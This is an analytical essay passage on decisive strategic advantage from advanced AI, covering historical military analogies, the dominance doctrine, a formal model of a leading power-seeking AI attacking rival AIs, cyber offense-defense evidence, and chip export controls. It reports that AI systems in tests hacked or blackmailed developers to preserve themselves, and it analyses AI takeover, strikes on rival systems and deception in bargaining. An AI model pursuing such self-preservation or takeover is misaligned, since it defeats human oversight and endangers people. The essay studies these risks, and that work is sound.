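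Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, which means progress at least ten times faster. At ten times the speed, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's 20- to 30-year technological lead in the Gulf War. A seven-month lead would equal only about six years. He thinks a lead of only months could also be decisive, but that would require a much faster takeoff.

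In the Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander argues that being first usually matters little. The pioneers of electricity, cars and computers got rich, but the balance of power hardly changed. He considers nuclear weapons an exception because a country either has them or does not. He expects AI to be more like stealth bombers, where a country without the best one has slightly worse planes, unless AI passes some threshold and improves itself explosively. The Gulf War suggests that many small improvements can also add up to an overwhelming advantage, but only when the weaker side is decades behind. The lags measured so far in AI are short, so an advantage that large would again require very fast progress.

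### Small shares and large coalitions

Any project also starts with only part of the world's resources. Christiano estimated that a billion-dollar team would need a 10,000-fold gain in productivity, which would bring it to $10 trillion a year, only about an eighth of world output in 2014. In the comments on Grace's notes, he added that after a 1,000-fold gain, the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries.

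Another participant replied that a project need not outproduce everyone, since it might only have to overpower the armed forces of the leading countries, or it could steal wealth faster than others created it. Christiano answered that AI seems better suited to production than to war, which takes large investments in personnel and equipment. But he thought that if AI research suddenly became by far the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might find that it had 90 percent. If the change were gradual, other people would notice and invest too.

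This objection is much stronger against a company than against a superpower. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if its productivity tripled while nobody else's rose, its output would equal that of all other countries combined. A decisive advantage would therefore most plausibly go to a project backed by a large state, or to an AI that has gained control of a state's resources.

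Other countries might unite against the leader. Kokotajlo gives the example of the Second World War, rating the Axis powers of 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world, which on the Elo formula gave them a 15 percent chance of victory. But the coalition against them took years to form, and the Soviet Union and the United States joined only after they were attacked. A coalition against an AI project might have only a few months, and its members would first have to realize how far ahead the project was. They would also have to trust one another. Bostrom notes that the United States hid its atomic bomb project from its Soviet ally, and that Britain hid its success in breaking the German Enigma code.

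### The time it takes to build weapons

Kokotajlo's conversion assumes that everything speeds up equally. Germany in 1939 had better designs than the world of 1910, but it also had factories, trained crews and finished weapons that had taken decades to accumulate. An AI project could design new weapons in a week and still wait years for someone to build them.

If a follower is on the same path, it will have the same designs after a delay equal to its lag. The leader can then fight with weapons its opponent lacks only if

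time to build and deploy enough weapons < lead

The Manhattan Project took about three years to produce its first bombs. A leader with a six-month lead would have to work six times faster to complete a similar project within that time, and one with a seven-week lead about 22 times faster. Once the design is finished, faster research helps only if it also speeds up mining, construction and testing.

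Aschenbrenner expects robots to solve this problem by building factories that produce more robots, until the leader has millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. But the first robot factories also take time to build, and many of them would be visible to satellites. He also suggests that the first superintelligences might win with very little equipment, for example by hacking an opponent's military systems. This reply matters more because software can spread in hours. Hacking would work best against forces that depend heavily on networks and do not expect the attack. A country that feared such an attack could disconnect its most important weapons, though it would lose some of the benefits of modern communications.

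### Nuclear retaliation

Kokotajlo's historical examples leave out nuclear weapons, which may be the greatest obstacle to conquest today. His 30-year rule probably stopped applying once the major powers could destroy one another's cities. If it still held, the United States of today could conquer the world of 1996. But Russia had thousands of nuclear warheads that year, some on submarines, and current American defenses could not stop a large attack.

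Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would restore it. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, mouse-sized drones could sabotage them, and thousands of interceptors could meet each missile still launched. As an early sign, he cites Iran's attack on Israel, in which defenders reportedly intercepted 99 percent of 300 missiles.

Against nuclear weapons, 99 percent would not be enough. Three of Iran's 300 missiles would have gotten through. If a country has N warheads and the attacker stops each with probability p, then

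expected number that get through = N × (1 − p)
probability that none gets through = p^N

An attacker with a 99 percent chance of stopping each of 1,000 warheads would let ten through on average. To have even a 50 percent chance of stopping them all, it would need about a 99.93 percent chance of stopping each one.

The formula treats each warhead separately, but one flaw in the opponent's command system might let an attacker disable the whole arsenal at once, and one flaw in the attacker's own defenses might let hundreds of warheads through. The attacker could not fully test its plan in advance, and the opponent might launch when it noticed its submarines disappearing. Most governments would probably not take that risk, but an AI that placed little value on cities might, if enough power plants and computers survived for its purposes.

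### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are the most discussed precedents for a small group overpowering a much larger one. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo presents the conquests as evidence about AI, though he admits that he had not studied them in detail and that they prove nothing about AI.

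Historians attribute the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires to more than guns and horses. Macmillan's history textbook *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* also cites the conquerors' boldness and divisions within the empires. The Inca ruler Atahualpa had about 40,000 soldiers nearby when Pizarro's men ambushed and captured him. The Spaniards then formed alliances with local peoples as they marched on Cuzco, which fell in 1533. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* adds that smallpox killed thousands in the Aztec capital and badly weakened its defenders before Cortés took the city.

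Critics in Grace's reading group argued that the Spaniards therefore had far more than a few hundred men on their side, and that accidental disease accounted for much of their success. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could recruit allies too, and that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions in which the AI advises one side and somehow ends up in charge. On disease, he cited the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers and had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513 without help from epidemics. However, Afonso captured trading ports rather than whole civilizations.

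The conquests undermine the claim that a group must be stronger than everyone else combined. Cortés needed only to be useful to the Aztecs' enemies and then to outmaneuver these allies. But the famous cases are the successful ones. When Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, with similar weapons, only four survived. The Aztecs and Incas knew almost nothing about Europe when the Spaniards arrived, whereas governments already know about AI and have some reason to prepare.

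### The dominance doctrine

Some advocates of an American race to superintelligence combine many of these arguments into a broader view. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, call it the dominance doctrine. They contrast it with an extinction doctrine, which expects humanity to lose control of superintelligent AI, and a replacement doctrine, which expects AI to take over many jobs without overturning the international order. The dominance doctrine rests on four main premises:

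1. Developers can build superintelligence soon.
2. Once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage will keep growing until nobody can catch up.
3. The people who build superintelligence will be able to control it.
4. They will then be able to neutralize every opponent quickly, at little cost to themselves.

The premise that victory would be easy has the least support. There are at least some signs of faster AI research in current data, but nobody has shown that AI could disable a large nuclear arsenal, and the weapons that might do it do not exist. The Gulf War and the Spanish conquests involved opponents without nuclear weapons. Mateusz accepts that such a technology may be possible in principle, but doubts that the United States could develop it soon enough to justify a race.

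Developers may also be unable to control a superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues report that, in tests, existing AI systems have hacked or blackmailed their developers to preserve themselves, though they are not yet capable enough to succeed outside a test. The second and third premises are also in tension, because a faster takeoff gives the leader a larger advantage over its rivals but a smaller chance of controlling what it has built. Alexander points out that if an AI goes from slightly above human level to godlike abilities overnight, nobody will have time to correct its faults.

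If the builders lose control of the AI, it matters less whether victory would be easy. Mateusz notes that an AI might be able to take over or badly destabilize civilization even if it couldn't give any country dominance without doing morally unacceptable harm. A government that wants to protect its values has to care how many people die, but an AI with other goals might accept a victory that left much of the world in ruins.

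An advantage can also be large without being decisive. Mateusz describes one scenario in which the United States would eventually win a war against China and its allies but suffer heavy losses, and another in which it gained only a stronger position in negotiations. If neither side pulled ahead, the result might resemble the Cold War, with proxy wars and more destructive weapons. Even if the dominance doctrine is mistaken, belief in it could lead to war, because China's leaders might attack first if they expected the United States to gain a decisive advantage soon.

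## Whether a first advanced system could disable later ones in time

A large advantage stops rivals only if its holder uses it before they can protect themselves. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, models this as a race between a leading AI system that prepares an attack and a later one that prepares its defenses. The competitors are AI systems that act on their own, not the companies that build them. The draft has probably not appeared in a journal, since it is missing from both PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, and *Collected Center Publications*, the publication list of Goldstein's research center.

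Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider only general AI systems that seek power, make plans and understand what they could do with more power. They take their definitions of planning and strategic awareness from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). They ask how many such systems will survive if people build at least one. They hope for more than one, because they think humans would then be less likely to lose all influence.

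### The four times

The model has four quantities, each a length of time:

- Takeoff time (TT) runs from a system's creation until it is free to pursue its own goals and able to carry out an attack or a defense. It can end before the system is superintelligent.
- Lag time (LT) is how much later the follower's takeoff begins.
- Attack time (AT) is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
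- Defense time (DT) is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and complete a defense.

An attack here means any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defense in place. In the basic model, the leader attacks and the follower defends as soon as each can. The attack succeeds if and only if the follower's defense is unfinished.

Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the two events happen at these times:

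leader's attack = TT + AT
follower's defense = LT + TT + DT

The outcome is unipolar if the attack comes first, that is, if TT + AT < LT + TT + DT. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

AT < DT + LT

Suppose an attack takes 10 days and a defense takes 5. If the follower lags by 90 days, its defense will be ready 95 days after the leader finishes its takeoff, so the leader wins easily. If it lags by 3 days, its defense will be ready after 8 days and both systems survive. The follower must lag by less than 5 days, the attack time minus the defense time, to be ready before the attack is complete. Even a lag of 8 days, the time OpenAI needed to match Anthropic's record score in November 2026, would be too long for the follower to defend itself.

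Takeoff time cancels only because the model gives both systems the same one. If the leader's takeoff lasts T₁ and the follower's T₂, the condition becomes

AT < DT + LT + (T₂ − T₁)

In the example with the 3-day lag, the follower loses after all if its takeoff lasts 4 days longer. With the 90-day lag, it survives if its takeoff is 86 days shorter. A follower might be faster because it can copy the leader's methods, or slower because its developers spend time on safety. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that safety constraints might also make a system slightly less capable, an effect researchers call an alignment tax.

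The shape of the takeoff makes no difference in their model either, contrary to Bostrom's argument that a late speed-up favors the leader. This is because the lag stays the same and an attack's chance of success does not depend on how much stronger the attacker is. They acknowledge that the shape would matter if stronger attackers were more likely to succeed.

### From guesses to probabilities

Nobody knows how long any of these steps would take. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest two ways to work with guesses. One uses only the order of the three remaining times. If the lag is longer than the attack time, the leader can strike before the follower has finished its takeoff. If defense takes longer than attack, the leader wins even with almost no lag. In their example, the lag is probably months and the other two times are days, and the probability that at least one of these conditions holds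 is 92 percent. That figure is a minimum for the leader's chance of winning, because the leader might also win in some cases where the lag and the defense time together exceed the attack time but neither does alone.

The other method gives each time a probability distribution. Suppose the three times are independent and normally distributed, with means of 30 days for attack, 20 for defense and 15 for lag, and a standard deviation of 10 days each. The leader's margin is DT + LT − AT, which is also normally distributed:

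mean = 20 + 15 − 30 = 5 days
standard deviation = √(10² + 10² + 10²) ≈ 17.3 days

The leader is the single survivor if the margin is above zero. The mean margin is 0.29 standard deviations above zero, so the chance of this is about 61 percent.

This figure depends heavily on the guesses. It rises to 99 percent if the mean lag is seven weeks, the median time that recent models have held first place, and would fall almost to zero if the attack required a year of building factories and weapons. The distributions are also approximate. A normal distribution with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 10 gives the lag a 7 percent chance of being negative, which would mean that the follower was the leader. Attack and defense times are probably not independent either, because the same skills and computing power would shorten both. If their correlation is 0.8, the chance of a single survivor is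 66 percent.

### Whether attack is faster than defense

The offense-defense balance, meaning the relative ease of attacking and defending, affects whether a leader has any reason to strike. According to *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, a leader needs a preemptive attack only if it could not realistically defend itself later. If defense is easier, building defenses makes at least as much sense as attacking.

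Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it fairly likely that attack will be faster, based on research in cybersecurity. An attacker needs one flaw that the defender has not fixed. If each side has only enough resources to find one flaw, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. With enough resources, however, the defender can find and fix nearly all of them. To see how this works, suppose a system has 100 flaws and each side independently finds the same share of them. The attacker can use the ones that only it has found:

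| Share of flaws that each side finds | Average number the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 |

More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Two very capable AI systems might both find almost every flaw, which would favor defense, but only if the follower has time to finish its search. The follower would also benefit if the two systems were similar, because they would then tend to find the same flaws.

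Current research does not settle whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in hacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI is contributing to faster and larger attacks, but its effect on how often they happen is unknown. The answer depends partly on who gets access to the models and on whether defenders can check that AI tools are reliable. A hospital, for example, cannot let an untested program change its systems, a constraint that criminals don't face.

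*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) cites research predicting that AI agents will help attackers more than defenders. Attackers can keep trying after many failures if each attempt is cheap, so their AI does not have to be an expert hacker. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also thinks attackers can use AI more freely than defenders and expects AI-enabled attacks to increase. But Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June 2026 and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

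The best evidence that frontier AI helps defenders comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave a group of large American organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these organizations mainly with Chinese technology firms, which could not use the model. The organizations with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms, and took no longer to fix them. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the flaws in the Glasswing group within a month of disclosure, and that share fell by 0.9 percentage points afterward.

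The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that nobody was attacking, while the number exploited did not change. Mosk takes this as a sign that the model found flaws before attackers did. He could not observe whether users installed the repairs, and Anthropic did not choose the firms at random. His comparison also relies on disclosures, which don't show how many flaws remain.

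Even if Mosk is right, Glasswing reversed the order of events in the model, because the defenders had the best AI first and the attackers had weaker tools. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider a leader that attacks while its rival has no comparable system, and the finding that firms without access fell behind is more relevant to that case. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) similarly argues that organizations with old systems and small budgets face attackers with better AI but may be unable to adopt AI defenses. The article extends this reasoning to countries, which can lose access to foreign models if the supplier or its government withdraws it.

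Some obstacles that defenders face today might disappear in a contest between AI systems. For example, an AI that controls its own computers would not have to wait for a manager to approve a repair. But ordinary hacking is weak evidence of how long it would take to disempower a rival permanently, because stealing data from a company is much easier than destroying every copy of an AI system and ensuring that nobody can rebuild it.

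### When attacking would be worth the risk

In the basic model, the leader always attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then assume that each system weighs the possible outcomes by how likely and how valuable they are. Let p be the leader's estimate of its chance of victory, which includes the chance that the follower will not bother to defend. Let V be the value it places on victory, F the value of a failed attack and N the value of not attacking. It attacks if

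p·V + (1 − p)·F > N

or, rearranged,

p > (N − F) / (V − F)

The numbers below are only illustrations.

| | Victory (V) | No attack (N) | Failure (F) | The leader attacks if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| Failure brings retaliation | 100 | 60 | −100 | 80% |
| Living with a rival is nearly as good as victory | 100 | 90 | 0 | 90% |
| Failure costs little | 100 | 60 | 55 | 11% |

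With the 61 percent chance from the earlier example, the leader would narrowly choose to attack in the starting case. It would hold back if it expected severe retaliation or had little to gain from eliminating its rival.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the value of victory to be far above the other two, because a surviving rival could interfere with the leader's plans or overtake it and attack. They conclude that a leader will usually attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. They also expect a follower to defend itself if it has any chance of finishing in time. This ignores what the follower gives up to defend itself, but that loss would have to be very large to change the decision. If survival is worth 100 and the loss is 2, defending is worthwhile when it raises the chance of survival by more than 2 percentage points.

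The follower could also attack, and the leader could defend. Because the follower starts later, its attack on a defending leader succeeds only if AT + LT < DT, which has about a 7 percent chance under the same distributions as before. If the leader instead attacks while the follower is still preparing its own attack, the follower has no defense and loses. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect the leader to attack and the follower to defend even when each system is free to choose.

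### Not knowing who is first

A real AI system might not know whether a secret rival is ahead of it, which makes an attack less promising. If it thinks it is equally likely to be the leader or the follower, its chance of defeating a rival that defends is the average of 61 percent (as leader) and 7 percent (as follower). That is about 34 percent, too low to justify an attack in the starting case above. The system also has more reason to fear that someone else is preparing an attack, which a completed defense would protect it against.

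Uncertainty favors defense only if a defense is likely to be ready in time. Suppose an attack takes 10 days, a defense takes 100, and the follower is 15 days behind the leader. Neither system could finish a defense before the other attacked, so each would do better by attacking, whether it was ahead or behind. If defense is that slow, uncertainty could make both systems more likely to attack.

### Several rivals

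To produce a unipolar outcome, an attacker has to defeat every rival. If it had a 61 percent chance against each, independent of the others, its chance of defeating them all would be about 38 percent with two rivals and 14 percent with four. It would also have to divide its resources, which would lengthen each attack. Defense becomes more attractive as the number of rivals grows, because there are more potential attackers and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that a single completed defense works against all of them.

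In practice, the chances would not be independent. If the rivals used the same chips and software, one attack might disable them all, and the chance of total victory could stay close to 61 percent. But the rivals could help each other. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) predicts that AI defenders will share what they discover. Attackers have more reason to keep their methods secret, because sharing them could alert defenders. So a system that was attacked could warn the others, unless the leader struck them all at once.

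A leader might gain most of what it wants by disabling only the one or two rivals closest to it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention such partial victories but do not include them in their calculations.

### Proposals to keep more than one system in the race

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a multipolar outcome, so they propose ways to make a successful attack less likely or less attractive. A reader who thinks one system would be safer can reverse these proposals.

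| Proposal | Intended effect |
|---|---|
| Fix flaws in each system before its takeoff ends | Shortens defense time |
| Encourage more projects | Shortens the lag between neighbors |
| Limit all systems' access to resources | Lengthens attack time more than it helps the attacker |
| Hide each system's capabilities from the others | Makes the leader less sure of victory |
| Keep each system unsure whether it is first | Makes attack riskier and defense more valuable |
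| Give systems limited goals or little concern for the distant future | Makes victory less valuable |
| Encourage trade between systems | Makes a failed attack more costly |
| Encourage different designs | Forces the attacker to plan separate attacks |

More AI projects may make it harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking systems at all, and harder to detect and shut down dangerous ones. If the systems' designs vary more, a safety method that works for one may fail for another.

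The proposal to limit resources also depends on how scarcity affects the lag. In its example, an attack takes 100 days, a defense takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the leader wins by one day. If scarcity makes attack and defense take 50 percent longer but leaves the lag unchanged, the attack takes 150 days and the follower is safe after 126. But scarcity could also delay the follower's takeoff. If the lag grew by 50 percent too, the follower would need 151.5 days and would lose again. Limits on resources help the follower only if they slow attacks by more days than they add to the lag and the defense combined.

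It would also be hard to give every system limited goals. A developer that didn't limit its system's goals might build one that attacks, and its rivals' restraint would help it win. Fixing flaws in advance is more robust because each developer benefits from doing it, whatever the others do.

### Whether the systems could make a deal

Conflict destroys resources, so both sides can usually do better by agreeing on the division they would expect from fighting. Suppose the leader has a 61 percent chance of winning everything, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of the total in a fight, whoever wins. On average, the leader gets 51 percent from fighting and the follower gets 29 percent. Any agreement that gives the leader between 51 and 71 percent is better for both, but the model leaves out such deals.

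Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this choice with the work of the political scientist James Fearon, who in 1995 asked why rational states ever go to war. They cite two of his conditions under which bargaining can fail:

1. The two sides have private information, for example about their strength, and reasons to misrepresent it.
2. They cannot trust each other to keep an agreement, because one of them would gain by breaking it.

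AI systems could have trouble both verifying each other's strength and trusting each other. A leader that wanted a larger share would have reason to exaggerate its strength, and it could not easily prove its claims. If it revealed a flaw in the follower that it planned to exploit, the follower would fix the flaw. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the follower also has no reason to give anything up, because the leader could take the concession and attack anyway. The concession might also make the leader stronger.

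They also suggest that the leader's chance of winning would stay the same or grow over time. This fits poorly with their main model, in which the leader's chance drops to zero once the follower completes its defense. The problem of trust is different in that model, because the leader can win now but not later, and the follower cannot credibly promise to remain defenseless.

AI systems might be able to solve these problems better than governments can. They could agree to inspect each other's code, or jointly build a new system that pursues a compromise between their goals. Each would still have to check that the other had not hidden a second copy elsewhere, and reading a system's code may not reveal what it will do. If they succeeded in building a joint system, it would make the decisions, so the result might count as a singleton reached through bargaining, without an attack.

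A system that places a high value on keeping its promises can still maximize expected utility, though Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that systems with built-in drives to tell the truth and keep agreements would not. If developers managed to build that preference into their systems, much of the case for inevitable conflict would no longer hold. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do accept that a leader with much to gain from trade might keep an agreement, and that this would favor a multipolar outcome.

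One of their proposals, hiding capabilities, could backfire if deals are possible. Secrecy makes a leader less confident that an attack would succeed, but it also makes it harder for the two sides to agree on what each would get from a fight. They acknowledge that secrecy helps in their model partly because the model excludes bargaining.

### Attacks that partly succeed

Real attacks can have more than two outcomes, because a defender can have several layers of protection and a partly finished defense may still stop some attacks. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that the chance of at least one breach is sensitive to the relative speed of attack and defense.

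In a simple model, an attacker has to get past several layers of defense, and at each one it must get through before the defender detects it. If the defender is nine times as fast, the attacker gets past one layer 10 percent of the time and past three layers 0.1 percent of the time. If the defender is only three times as fast, the chance of getting past all three rises to 1.6 percent. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one breach rises from about 10 percent to about 79 percent. Two more layers would bring the chance of a breach per attempt back to about 0.1 percent. Defenders can also slow the attacker, for example by limiting how fast data can leave a network or by requiring human approval for risky actions.

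Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest replacing certain victory with a probability that depends on the resources of each side. If C₁ and C₂ are the amounts of computing power that the leader and the follower spend on the conflict, one such formula is

chance that the leader wins = C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)

where m measures how much an advantage counts. A leader with twice the computing power wins 67 percent of the time if m is 1 and 94 percent if m is 4. A longer lag would then help the leader in two ways, by giving it more time and by widening the gap in strength.

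### Defenses that already exist

In the basic model, a follower starts with no protection. But its developer and government have defenses long before its takeoff ends. If earlier work brings the completion of the defense forward by H days, the condition for a unipolar outcome becomes

AT < DT + LT − H

In the first example, with a 90-day lag, the follower would survive if H were more than 85 days. Its developer could prepare much of the defense with older AI models, as the Glasswing firms did. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes how AI can help find weaknesses and detect threats. Computer Weekly reports that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, has drawn up a blueprint for a national defense in which AI agents would find weaknesses and protect against them, in some cases without human intervention. The blueprint is still a plan, and defenses that stop today's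 attackers might fail against a much more capable AI.

Nuclear weapons are another existing defense. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a takeoff lasting months or years would probably give China time to notice an American lead and respond. However, nuclear weapons protect the state better than they protect its AI project. A government might not risk nuclear war over the sabotage of a data center, especially if it could not prove who was responsible.

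The leader can also prepare early, which would shorten its attack time just as early repairs shorten the follower's defense time. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that major cyberattacks take a long time to prepare, so states gain access to each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. A leading system could do the same during the lag, or use access that its government already has.

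### More than one encounter

The model ends after a single round. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider this reasonable because the first encounter may settle the matter. A win for the leader would settle it, but if the attack failed, the leader could try again, and the defense might fail later. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, the leader would have a 64 percent chance of winning at least once in 20 attempts.

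Further rounds also allow retaliation. In a single round, the leader loses little from a failed attack beyond the resources it spent and any penalty the model assumes. Over many rounds, the follower could strike back, refuse to trade or join with others against the leader. A leader that expected this would need a higher chance of victory before it attacked. Repetition could also make agreements easier to keep, since each side would lose future benefits by cheating. This works only if both sides expect to survive the next attack. If one successful strike would end the contest permanently, the threat of later punishment would do little to deter a leader confident of winning.

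## Keeping chips, models and know-how from rivals

A follower only a few days behind may complete its defenses before the leader can attack, so a leader that wants to stay ahead has reason to lengthen its lead early. Blocking is any deliberate effort to prevent or delay other projects' development of advanced AI. Denial is a relatively mild form of blocking in which the leader or its government withholds something a rival needs but does not damage what the rival already has.

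| Means | What it withholds | From whom | Cost to the leader's side | Common ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Computing power | Companies from certain countries | Lost sales, retaliation | Smuggling, renting abroad, permitted chips, homemade chips |
| Security for model weights | Finished models | Thieves, including foreign states | Expensive facilities, slower work | Bribed or careless staff, distillation, open-weight models |
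| Secrecy about methods | Algorithms and engineering know-how | All competitors | Less exchange of ideas | Conversation, spying, independent discovery |
| Limits on hiring and movement | People who know the methods | Competitors and foreign governments | Fewer recruits, unhappy staff | Higher pay, waiting until the limit ends |

### How much time denial buys

Suppose a rival's effective compute grows by a factor g each year, and a control divides it by k. The rival will still reach every level it would have reached, but later, because it first has to grow k-fold to make up the loss:

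delay in years = log k ÷ log g

| Cut in the rival's effective compute | Fourfold yearly growth | Tenfold | Fifteenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| By half | 6 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| Tenfold | 20 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| Hundredfold | 40 months | 24 months | 20 months |

The faster columns are probably more accurate. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, estimates that effective compute grows about threefold a year from better algorithms and about fivefold from larger training runs, or about fifteenfold in total.

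The size of the cut is harder to estimate because it depends on how much compute the rival would have had without the control. China has had only about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States since 2022, but its companies also spend less. If China would otherwise have had twice as much, the controls halved its compute and delayed it by about four months, assuming tenfold annual growth.

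The formula assumes, above all, that the control leaves the rival's growth rate unchanged. Suppose a control cuts a rival's compute tenfold, and consider the level the rival would have reached in three years at tenfold growth:

| Rival's yearly growth after the cut | Time to reach that level | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 5.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Tenfold | 4 years | 1 year |
| Fifteenfold | 3.4 years | 5 months |

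At fifteenfold growth, the rival would return to its old path in less than six years. A control could therefore leave the rival better off in the long run if it provokes a large enough effort to replace the missing chips.

A chip ban could also slow a rival's growth by cutting it off from the hardware progress that Fogelson and colleagues assume all developers share. If the rival had only the threefold yearly gain from algorithms, it would need 2.1 years to make up for a tenfold cut in computing power.

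The formula also assumes that the cut is sudden, but a ban on new chips does not remove the old ones. If a rival's stock would have tripled each year but instead stays the same, then after one year the rival has a third of the chips it would have had, and after two years a ninth. Finally, the formula assumes that the rival keeps dividing its chips among its developers as before. If five Chinese companies had equal shares and their government gave all the chips to one, that company would have five times as many. Export controls could thus reduce the number of Chinese projects without delaying the best one much.

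### What the United States sells and what China accepts

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In January 2026, it relaxed the rules for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, which are two generations behind the company's newest. Officials now decide license applications case by case instead of presuming they will deny them. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what its maker sells in the United States. Exporters must also show that the sales will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips.

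By May, the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). One reason was that Chinese companies held back after guidance from their own government. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, followed in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

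About 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were held up in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The stockpile figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Even at $25,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $15 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended in October. That sum may include other chips of the same generation, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

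Nvidia then stopped these shipments. Its interim chief executive announced this on November 17 without giving a reason, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports.

The shortage in China is therefore partly a result of China's own policy. American rules kept out the newest chips, but Beijing also kept out many of the older ones that Washington was willing to sell. Chinese buyers still wanted the older chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than $900,000 in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier.

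### Renting and smuggling

For years, Chinese companies could legally rent chips they were barred from buying. The US Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no hardware, software or technology. In January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was among the largest customers of several American cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data center capacity within a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

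The department reversed this position in November 2026. Its new rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this amount at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 750 H100s would take more than two years to do the computation used to train GPT-4, and about seven months for Kimi K2.5. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), data centers that already give a Chinese company access to more than the set amount have 90 days to get a license.

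The limit applies to each data center or group of linked data centers, so a company might still rent small amounts at many unconnected sites. That would work better for answering customers' requests than for training, which needs chips that work closely together. Suppliers must ask data centers who their customers are, and customers may lie. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had earlier supported a bill to give it this power, apparently because it thought existing law was insufficient.

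Smuggling continues, but the known cases are small compared with what a frontier project uses. In October 2026, US authorities arrested a California businessman, Greg Lui, and charged him with smuggling more than $300 million of hardware to China. Prosecutors allege that his false papers named customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where the hardware could go without a license, and that freight companies then sent it on to China (Los Angeles Times, *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, 2026).

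A larger case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that allegedly helped move about $2 billion of Nvidia chips into China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Megaspeed says it obeys the law, and prosecutors have not announced charges against it. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that, in all, the US government has charged 17 people in six investigations over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars.

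One order in the Lui case was for 27 H100 servers at a total of $7.6 million. If each server held eight chips, as is usual, the price was about $35,000 a chip. At that price, $2 billion would buy about 57,000 chips. Undetected smuggling could be several times larger and still fall far short of a million chips.

### Permitted and homemade chips

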